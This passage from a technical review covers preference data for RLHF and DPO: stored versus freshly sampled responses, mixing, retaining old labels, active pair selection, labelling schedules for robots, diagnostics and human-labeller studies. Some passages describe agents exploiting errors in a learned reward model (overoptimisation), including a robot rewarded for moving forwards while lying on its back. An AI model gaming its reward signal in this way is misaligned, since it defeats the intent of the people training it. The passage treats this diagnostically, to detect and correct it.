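The coverage argument favours new responses over old ones from the same model, but it leaves open what happens when the stored responses come from better models. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models for two rounds of DPO with every combination of stored and new responses. The prompts and stored responses came from UltraFeedback, and the same judge model, PairRM, labelled both the stored and new responses. The scores are percentage win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a judge model compares each response with a reference response. They are corrected for length because judges tend to favour long responses.

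| Training data | Llama-3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Stored | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| New | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Stored, then stored | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Stored, then new | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| New, then stored | 36.4 | about 22 | 5.7 |
| New, then new | 44.5 | about 19 | 5.6 |

New responses were always better for Llama-3, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Zephyr scored highest with stored responses first and new ones second, 14 points above its score after two rounds of new responses. Phi-2 did better with stored data, but its scores were all within about two points of one another, so this result is less convincing.

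Sun and colleagues conclude that training has two stages. A model first needs diverse responses to learn what the judge prefers, then high-quality ones to refine its behaviour. They propose identifying a model's stage by testing whether the stored responses or the model's own are closer to what the judge favours. Zephyr's results suggest a more specific reason, as the model apparently needed to train on fuller responses before its own were worth comparing. Its responses were less than half as long as Llama-3's at the start, and training on stored pairs more than doubled their length.

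Li and Khashabi mixed the two sources within a single round. They used DPO on two models with 8 billion parameters, a 27-billion-parameter reward model as the judge of new pairs, and the same number of pairs for every method. Their usual mixture draws from the stored dataset and the starting model with equal probability. On AlpacaEval 2.0, again with the correction for length, the win rates were:

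| Model and dataset | Stored | New | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, UltraFeedback | 14.2 | 15.2 | 20.6 |
| Tulu 3, HelpSteer2 | 14.7 | 15.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1, UltraFeedback | 27.9 | 27.3 | 29.4 |
| Llama 3.1, HelpSteer2 | 24.8 | 25.1 | 29.1 |

Mixing stored and newly sampled responses gave better results than using a single source in every comparison. The paper's abstract reports an average gain of 6.03 points over a single source, but that figure matches the Tulu 3 results alone. The same calculation for Llama 3.1 gives 3.0 points. On UltraFeedback, an even split also did better than the other ratios tested.

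Whether new or stored responses worked better depended on the type of task. With Llama 3.1, training on new responses gave a win rate 5.7 points higher than training on stored ones for mathematics and 7.0 points higher for coding, but 2.9 points lower for creative writing and 3.3 points lower for personal recommendations. Response length didn't explain the pattern. A plausible reason is that mathematics problems have a right answer, so the most useful labels correct mistakes the model actually makes. Stories can be good in many ways, and other models' stories may show some that this model wouldn't try. The evidence for open-ended tasks is weaker because the gaps are smaller and the responses were judged by models rather than by readers, whose tastes differ.

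Li and Khashabi tested whether variety alone could explain the mixture's success. They made the Llama model's own responses more varied by sampling more randomly or by asking for a different response each time. This lowered the responses' quality, and the models trained on them did worse. The mixture's responses had much higher average rewards. Keeping only the best 40% of UltraFeedback's pairs and mixing them with an equal number of new pairs improved the results further.

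This helps explain why a half-and-half mixture worked here, even though QPA did worse in control tasks when half of its queries came from the whole replay buffer. The buffer contained the agent's own earlier attempts, while UltraFeedback contains responses from stronger models.

Stored responses from a weaker source are less useful. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, replaced EuroLLM-9B's responses with those of a smaller model, aya-3B. The gains over the untrained model never exceeded 1.7 points and were often close to zero or slightly negative, whereas training on EuroLLM-9B's own responses had improved results in 10 of 14 settings. The paper attributes the gap to which model wrote the responses, not to their quality, but a result from a 3-billion-parameter model doesn't rule out that GPT-4's responses would have helped.

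*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes an option for developers who lack the resources to sample and label responses repeatedly. The current model generates one batch of responses before DPO training starts or resumes, and the developer mixes the labelled pairs with existing data. This requires only one labelling session, but the batch becomes less representative of the model's outputs as training continues.

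### Labels from earlier rounds

When developers label in rounds, they also have to decide what to do with the earlier labels. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter language model. In each round, the latest model wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled them in place of people. The researchers compared three ways to build the training set for the next, much smaller reward model:

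- keep all the comparisons, which gives 4,000 by the fourth round
- keep only the latest 1,000
- sample 1,000 from all the rounds so far.

The main concern was overoptimisation, in which the language model's score from the learned reward model keeps rising while its true score stalls or falls. After the first round, the true score fell below zero once the model moved far enough from its starting point. By the fourth round, all three methods prevented this collapse. Keeping all the labels gave the highest true scores, especially at moderate distances from the starting model, while keeping a sample was only slightly better than using the latest labels alone.

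The best-performing method trained the reward model on four times as much data, so the experiment doesn't show that an old label is as useful as a new one. But all three methods used 4,000 labels in total, and discarding 3,000 of them only reduced the amount of computation. This is a strong argument for keeping old labels when labels are expensive.

Old labels may have been especially useful because the language model restarted from its original version in every round of this test, so it had to pass through the region that the first labels covered each time. Restarting was also safer than continuing from the latest model. When the researchers continued from an overoptimised model, later rounds did not repair it, even with a better reward model. The gains shrank after three rounds under most of the methods, and some overoptimisation remained after four.

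By contrast, Kim and colleagues' basic algorithm trains only on the newest batch. This makes the mathematics easier to follow but does not justify discarding older labels in practice.

Developers can also reweight old labels instead of collecting new ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method that refits the reward model only once every few updates during training and gives more weight to comparisons whose responses have become more likely under the current model. It significantly outperformed the baselines on summarisation and chatbot tasks. The method requires the probability of each response under the model that wrote it, so it can't be used with many public datasets. Weighting also can't help if no stored response resembles what the model writes now.

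### Many responses for each label

Because responses are easy to sample, developers can generate many for each prompt and have only two labelled. *T-pro 2.0* (2025) describes a Russian-language model whose developers sampled 16 responses to each instruction from the model itself, scored them with a reward model, and paired the best with the worst to build 100,000 pairs. *AERO* (2026) samples 20 responses per prompt from the latest model. An ensemble of reward models labels the cases on which its members agree, and the labeller handles the rest. *AERO* uses the ensemble's labels to train the language model but not the ensemble, which would otherwise be learning from its own predictions.

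Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, give the most striking figures for sampling from the latest model. They trained Gemma models with 9 billion parameters on up to 200,000 prompts, with a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro in place of people. The four methods differed in how often they updated the source of the responses:

| Method | Source of responses | Choice of pair |
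|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model throughout | Random |
| Periodic | New model every 25,600 labels | Random |
| Online | New model every 64 labels | Random, from 16 responses |
| Online with exploration | New model every 64 labels | Greatest disagreement among 16 responses |

The last method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the offline method with 200,000. By then it had updated its model about 300 times, while the periodic method would still have been using the starting model. The researchers also project that a million labels would match a billion offline ones, but this extends the fitted curves far beyond the 200,000 labels they tested.

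The tenfold gain comes partly from new responses and partly from the choice of pairs and a correction that keeps online training stable. The correction adds a small positive number to every training signal, which prevents the collapse that earlier online methods suffered after improving for a while. The same simulated labeller supplied the training labels and judged the final models, so human labels might bring a smaller gain.

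In one of their examples, the prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative. The responses "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." had the least disagreement, while "positive" and "Neutral." had the most. The model can learn nothing useful from a labeller's choice between the first two.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, got very different results from choosing uncertain pairs. They didn't sample from the model in training at all. For each UltraFeedback prompt, 30 open models wrote one response each, and a selection rule picked two for a judge model to compare. An ensemble estimated each response's reward and a range of uncertainty around it. Suppose the ranges for three responses are:

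| Response | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| B | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| C | −0.5 | 0.5 |

InfoMax, which selects the most uncertain comparison, picks A and B because the chance that A wins could be anywhere from 21% to 85%. DeltaUCB, one of the two new rules, picks the pair with the largest plausible gap, which is B and C. The other new rule, DRTS, draws two sets of rewards at random from the ensemble's estimates, then pairs the best response under one with the worst under the other.

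The researchers used each resulting dataset to train a Tulu 3 model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table gives the gains over the base model's scores, which were 0.506 on average across four benchmarks and 0.290 on a reward-model benchmark:

| Selection rule | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Judge's best and worst of all 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
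| Large Qwen model over small one, no judge | +0.137 | +0.100 |
| DRTS | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.339 |

For DPO, uncertain pairs were worse than random ones, and pairs with a large gap were much better. Just 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB beat 60,000 random ones. Always preferring a large Qwen model's response to a small one's needed no labels and worked well with DPO, but it produced a poor reward model and did much worse with two alternatives to DPO.

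The difference from Asghari and colleagues' results may depend on whether the labels train a reward model or train the language model directly through DPO. A reward model can use a close comparison to improve its scores for many other responses. DPO trains the language model on the two responses being compared, so a close comparison between two good ones teaches it to avoid a good response. InfoMax's results fit this explanation, since it did no worse than random choice when the labels trained a reward model.

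The benefit again depended on the task. Compared with random pairs, DRTS added 0.18 on AlpacaEval 2.0 but only 0.03 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Melikidze and colleagues didn't test pairs from the model in training, so their results can't show whether such pairs would have helped more with mathematics, as Li and Khashabi's results would suggest. Their approach also needs fewer labels but more computing, because it generates 30 responses to each of 60,000 prompts, or 1.8 million in total.

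### Starting from stored preferences and adding queries

A stored dataset can also guide the choice of new queries. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, do this with an algorithm called PSPL, short for posterior sampling for preference learning. It keeps a probability distribution over possible reward functions and another over the environment's dynamics, and works as follows:

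1. The program updates both distributions using the stored comparisons.
2. It draws two reward functions and two versions of the dynamics, and computes the best policy for each combination.
3. It runs each policy once, and a person compares the two trajectories.
4. It updates the distributions with the result and returns to step 2.

Each new query compares fresh behaviour from two policies that, given the stored data, could plausibly be the best. When the labels run out, the program outputs the best policy for the most probable reward function and dynamics.

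Suppose only three reward functions are possible and the stored comparisons give them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The two draws will differ 54% of the time. Once the probabilities reach 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, they will differ 19% of the time. The program explores less as evidence accumulates, and a larger stored dataset lets it start with probabilities closer to the second set.

PSPL also accounts for how reliable the stored labels are. One parameter describes how consistently the rater chooses the trajectory they consider better, and another describes how well they know the true reward, so labels from a careless rater change the distribution less. On two small control problems, RiverSwim and MountainCar, the final policy improved with more stored comparisons and with more competent raters. PSPL also did better than two earlier algorithms, though one of them could not use the stored data.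 On an image-generation task with a public dataset of over 500,000 human preferences, PSPL's example images scored higher than those of the other algorithm.

The exact calculation is impractical for most problems, so the working version approximates each draw. It leaves out a random 40% of the stored comparisons and 25% of the new ones, adds noise to its initial assumptions, and refits the reward function. It still has to compute two new policies for every label, which for a large language model could mean two training runs per label. Asghari and colleagues avoid this by sampling all the responses from one language model and estimating uncertainty with 100 pairs of small networks attached to a shared reward model, which increases the number of parameters by less than 5%.

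## Planning a labelling run and checking that it works

Fresh behaviour is harder to get from a robot than from a language model, which can generate as many responses as its developers want to rank. A robot produces new behaviour only as fast as it moves, so a single labelling session can use up all of its recent behaviour.

With the settings Hu and colleagues used, a run on a simulated four-legged robot collects 1,000 labels in ten sessions of 100, one every 30,000 steps. Segments last 50 steps, episodes last 1,000, and the program draws its queries from the ten latest trajectories. Those trajectories divide into 10 × 1,000 / 50 = 200 non-overlapping segments, exactly the number needed for a session of 100 pairs. Unless some footage appears twice, the labeller sees every segment, and the program can only choose which ones to pair.

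The shortage is easy to miss because segments can overlap. A ranking rule can still choose from 45 million pairs, but many show nearly the same footage. If the program picks 200 starting points at random, a step in the middle of an episode has about a 35% chance of never appearing, while other steps appear several times. Ranking probably makes the repetition worse, because the highest-scoring pairs tend to share the same few unusual moments. To keep one candidate pair in ten without repeating footage, the program would need 2,000 segments, or 100 trajectories, which the robot takes more than three sessions' worth of training to produce.

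The plan is still workable. QPA picks segments at random, so it doesn't need extra segments to rank, and with these settings it had a higher average score than PEBBLE. The shortage matters if someone adds a ranking rule to a recent window or if labellers skip pairs. If they skip 40%, 100 answers take 167 pairs, or 334 segments, but the window holds only 200.

### Making room for a choice

The table compares ways to relieve the shortage. The age column gives the age of the newest labelled segments in training steps, averaged over the time until the next session.

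| Plan | Recent segments available | Segments needed per session | Average age | Extra steps over the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten trajectories, 100 labels | 200 | 200 | 20,000 | 0 |
| Window of 30 trajectories | 600 | 200 | 30,000 | 0 |
| 25 labels every 7,500 steps | 200 | 50 | 8,750 | 0 |
| Ten special rollouts per session, added to the window | 400 | 200 | 17,500 | 100,000 |
| A fifth of segments from the whole buffer | 200 | 160, plus 40 from the buffer | 49,000 by the last session | 0 |

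A window of 30 trajectories covers everything since the previous session and lets the program discard two out of every three segments. But the labels then describe older behaviour, and Hu and colleagues found no improvement from a window of 50 when they trained a four-legged robot to run.

Smaller, more frequent sessions give the program more choice and make the labels fresher. *Residual Reward Models* provides some indirect evidence for them. It reports tests of PEBBLE on simulated robot-arm tasks with fewer labels than the usual 50 every 5,000 steps. PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60% with five labels per session (500 in all), and also with 50 labels every 20,000 steps (1,250 in all). It apparently stayed above 60% with ten labels every 5,000 steps (1,000 in all). So fewer labels in frequent sessions may have worked better than more labels in rare ones, but the test wasn't designed to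 compare these two schedules.

Varying session size seems less useful. Lee and colleagues compared equal sessions with schedules that began with sessions half or twice as large, using the same total number of labels and ten runs per task. Neither schedule helped much in most environments.

Taking a fifth of the segments from the whole buffer hardly relieves the shortage, and a similar mixture made QPA perform worse. Old segments are better used in a few deliberate comparisons with new behaviour.

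For a fast simulator, the evidence favours collecting 25 labels every 7,500 steps with a window of ten. If the labeller is available only ten times, the next choice is to run special rollouts, since 100,000 extra steps may take only a couple of minutes.

On a physical robot, those rollouts would take almost three hours, so the case for small sessions is stronger. At ten actions a second, the robot takes 12.5 minutes to run 7,500 steps, and a person can give 25 answers in less than two minutes. Someone probably has to be there to reset the robot anyway. If the clips look too alike, lengthening the window takes less time than collecting more behaviour.

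This advice for physical robots is based on costs rather than on experiments with real hardware. *Residual Reward Models* avoided labelling on the robot by training a simulated arm on scripted labels and then moving the finished policies to a real arm. Policies trained with PEBBLE succeeded in 95% of attempts at reaching and 90% at pushing, but in none at picking up a cube and carrying it to a target. Adding a simple hand-written reward to the learned one raised success on the cube task to 95%. Where a good simulator exists, labelling in simulation may be the best option.

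### Are the clips current, and do they differ?

The program can check whether clips are current by computing their log-likelihood under the latest policy. For a 50-step segment, a useful version is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{t=1}^{50}\left[\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)} \log \pi(a \mid s_t)\right]$$

The second term is the average log-likelihood of the policy's own actions in the same state, which the program can estimate by sampling a few. Subtracting it makes fresh segments score about zero on average, however random the policy is. The four-legged robot has 12 action dimensions, so if an older policy's actions had the same spread but were centred one standard deviation away in every dimension, its segments would average about −6.

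If the oldest segments in the window score far below the newest, the policy has changed since they were collected, and the programmer should shorten the window or hold labelling sessions more often. A score near zero is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show that the policy would still reach the segment's first state.

Similarity within a batch needs its own measure. One simple method is to rescale each state variable by its standard deviation in the replay buffer, average the variables over each clip, and compute the distance between the two clips in every pair. Averaging over the clip keeps two identical gaits from looking different because one starts on the left foot. The next step is to divide each distance by the median distance between random clips from the whole buffer. A typical result of 0.2 would mean that the labeller is comparing clips only a fifth as far apart as random ones.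 Computing the same distance between clips from different pairs reveals near-duplicate queries.

With ten trajectories, almost one in ten random queries compares two clips from the same episode. Forbidding such pairs is an easy first step. If the batch still looks repetitive, the programmer can lengthen the window or add rollouts with more random actions.

Skip and tie rates show whether people can tell the clips apart. The program should record the two separately, each as a fraction of the pairs shown. Many ties suggest that the clips are equally good, while many skips may mean that neither clip shows anything worth judging. It helps to include some random pairs in every session for comparison. If people skip the ranked pairs much more often than the random ones, the ranking rule is selecting pairs that are hard to judge. If they often skip both kinds, the problem is more likely the pool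 of clips.

The uncertainty-based rules in *B-Pref* showed that a high share of ties isn't always bad. Letting people skip pairs may also help. *RIME* (2024), a study of learning from unreliable labels, repeats *B-Pref*'s comparison of teachers on the four-legged walking task. PEBBLE averaged 620 points with a teacher that always chose, 743 with one that declared ties and 776 with one that skipped poor pairs. However, each teacher had only five runs, and MRN showed no such benefit.

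Hu and colleagues' published labelling function has two faults that anyone reusing it should fix. It discards skipped pairs without recording how many, and the line that finds them joins two array comparisons with Python's `and`, which causes an error whenever a session has more than one pair.

### Is the reward model learning the right thing?

Each labelling session can also test the reward model. Before refitting the model, the program can use it to predict the new answers and count how many predictions are correct. The count should include only randomly chosen pairs, because a rule that selects uncertain pairs will make the model look worse than it is. With 25 random pairs and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is eight percentage points, so the trend over several sessions is more informative than the result of any one session.

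Testing on older behaviour requires some sacrifice. If the program sets aside five answers per session and never trains on them, it uses 5% of the budget and has 45 older test pairs by the last session. The two accuracies together help to locate a problem:

| Fresh pairs | Older pairs | Likely problem | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | The model hasn't caught up with new behaviour | Label sooner, or refit from new random weights |
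| High | Low | The model has lost its grasp of old behaviour, which the agent still trains on | Train on all the labels and add some comparisons of old with new |
| Low | Low | Unreliable answers, or a model that fits poorly | Repeat some pairs and check the instructions |
| High | High | If the agent is still poor, the fault is probably in its own training | Check the value estimates and the relabelled rewards |

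Whether a reward model's accuracy is low depends on how consistently people label. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a language-model study in which screened labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Suppose each labeller gives the commonly preferred answer with probability $q$, and their errors are independent. Two labellers then agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which equals 72.6% when $q$ is about 84%. Even a perfect reward model would therefore match only about 84% of individual answers. Showing labellers the same 20 pairs twice gives a rough estimate of this limit for the task at hand, although they may remember their first answers.

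If the labels are unreliable, improving them may be worth more than collecting extra ones. On the four-legged task, the *RIME* agent averaged 117 points when 30% of 2,000 scripted labels were wrong. Doubling the number of labels raised this to 301, while reducing the error rate to 20% raised it to 400. Those two results are too noisy to rank with confidence, but giving better labels also takes less of people's time than giving twice as many.

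In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) gave crowd workers five worked examples for a simulated driving task and discarded work that scored badly against a small set labelled by experts. Each measure improved accuracy, and together they brought agreement with the experts to 98%.

RIME filters the labels. It trains on those to which the reward model assigns a high enough probability and reverses those with a probability below 0.1%. This is risky with fresh behaviour because a surprising label may be correct, so RIME makes some allowance for unfamiliar clips. Label smoothing helped little in the same tests. With 30% wrong labels, PEBBLE scored 425 on a two-legged walking task with smoothing and 431 without it.

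A rising predicted reward can also be misleading. The program should save the policy at every session and later show people clips from the saved policy beside clips from the current one, in random order. It should score both with the latest reward model, because the scale of predicted rewards can change after each refit. If the model predicts that people will prefer the new behaviour 90% of the time but they do so only half the time, the agent is exploiting an error in the reward model. If the two policies were equally good, the new one would win 15 or more of 20 comparisons only about 2% of the time.

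When this check fails, the agent should stop training until people have labelled the overrated behaviour and the program has refitted the reward model and recomputed the stored rewards. The comparisons from the check also serve as labels that link old behaviour with new.

People need to watch the clips even in a simulator with a known reward. On Cheetah-run, Hu and colleagues' scripted teacher ranked a robot that was lying back but moving forwards above one standing still, because its formula counted only speed. An agent trained on such answers sometimes rolled over, while one trained on people's answers moved more naturally.

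### Judging a claim that one rule is better

Most published comparisons use a scripted teacher, which can answer any number of questions without tiring. The largest budget in *RIME* is 80,000 labels, for one hammering task. A person taking four seconds per label would need about 89 hours to provide that many.

The choice of teacher can change which method performs best. Driss and colleagues found that their population of agents and QPA performed about equally well on locomotion tasks when the teacher answered perfectly. With a teacher that answered at random when two returns were within 10% of each other, the population scored about 750 on Walker-walk, QPA about 400 and PEBBLE about 350.

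*RIME* tested PEBBLE and three successors, SURF, RUNE and MRN, ten times on each of six tasks, with label error rates of up to 30%. Averaged over the error rates, PEBBLE did better than all three successors on every task. The successors' extra label efficiency seems to have depended on clean labels.

Researchers now often add artificial mistakes to labels. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026), for example, randomly applies one of five kinds of noise from *B-Pref* to each label. This is better than assuming perfect answers, but people's mistakes aren't spread at random. They presumably cluster on pairs that look alike, which are common in recent windows.

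The number of runs also matters. It would take about 23 runs per method, instead of five, for QPA's lead over PEBBLE on the four-legged walking task to reach twice its standard error.

Some papers report the interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the runs when ranked by score. It is less sensitive to extreme results than the ordinary mean, but it can hide failures. If two runs out of ten score 0 and the rest score 900, the ordinary mean is 720 and the interquartile mean is 900. Someone who can afford only one run with human labels needs to know about the two failures.

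A reader should then check that the methods had the same candidate pool, measured in steps, and the same labelling schedule and replay rule. If the new method also changes exploration or replay, a claim about selection needs an experiment that changes only the selection rule. The test tasks should also resemble the intended one. *B-Pref* has two locomotion and two robot-arm tasks, all with exact state readings and frequent rewards, so success there is weak evidence about a robot that works from camera images.

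### Studies with real labellers

Several studies from 2024 and 2025 used people, with quite different aims:

| Study | Labellers | Labels | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RIME* | Five students with no robotics background | 100 | RIME and PEBBLE on a backflip task |
| Yuan and colleagues | About 100 crowd workers | 2,000 per Atari game, among other tasks | Human and scripted labels on fixed datasets |
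| *Residual Reward Models* | Five volunteers | 400 | PEBBLE with and without a hand-written reward |

The students in the *RIME* study knew only that the one-legged robot should do backflips. Their answers differed from an expert's scripted reward almost 40% of the time, not far from the 50% expected of random guesses. Yet the RIME agent learned to do consecutive backflips and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. This would be surprising if 40% of the answers had been random mistakes, given how badly agents did with 30% scripted errors. More likely, many disagreements were over close pairs, or the students valued something that the script didn't measure.

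Yuan and colleagues found that human labels could be better or worse than scripted ones, depending partly on the reward model. They tested three learning algorithms on three groups of simulated control tasks and averaged the results within each group, giving nine comparisons. With a reward model that scores each step separately, human labels gave lower averages in eight of the nine. With a transformer, which can consider the rest of the clip, they gave higher averages in six. Human labels also did better on all five Atari games, but the margin ranged from large in Breakout (34 points against 3) to negligible in Pong (18.6 against 18.5). Each result comes from only three runs.

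In the *Residual Reward Models* test, volunteers gave 20 answers every 10,000 steps to teach a simulated arm to open a window. The arm learned faster and succeeded more often when the hand-written reward was added. The volunteers could see each clip's total reward, so their answers were not fully independent of the script.

The instructions labellers receive can also affect the results. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), people labelled 50 pairs each after different kinds of training. Labels from people trained to judge by regret led to reward functions that produced near-optimal behaviour more often than labels from an untrained group. Labels from people trained to judge by summed reward gave comparatively poor results. A fair comparison of two selection rules therefore requires the same instructions, and preferably the same labellers, for both.

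None of these four studies compared old segments with fresh ones. Yuan and colleagues' labelling platform could support such a test because it works during online training and already includes random sampling and a sampler that favours near-current behaviour.
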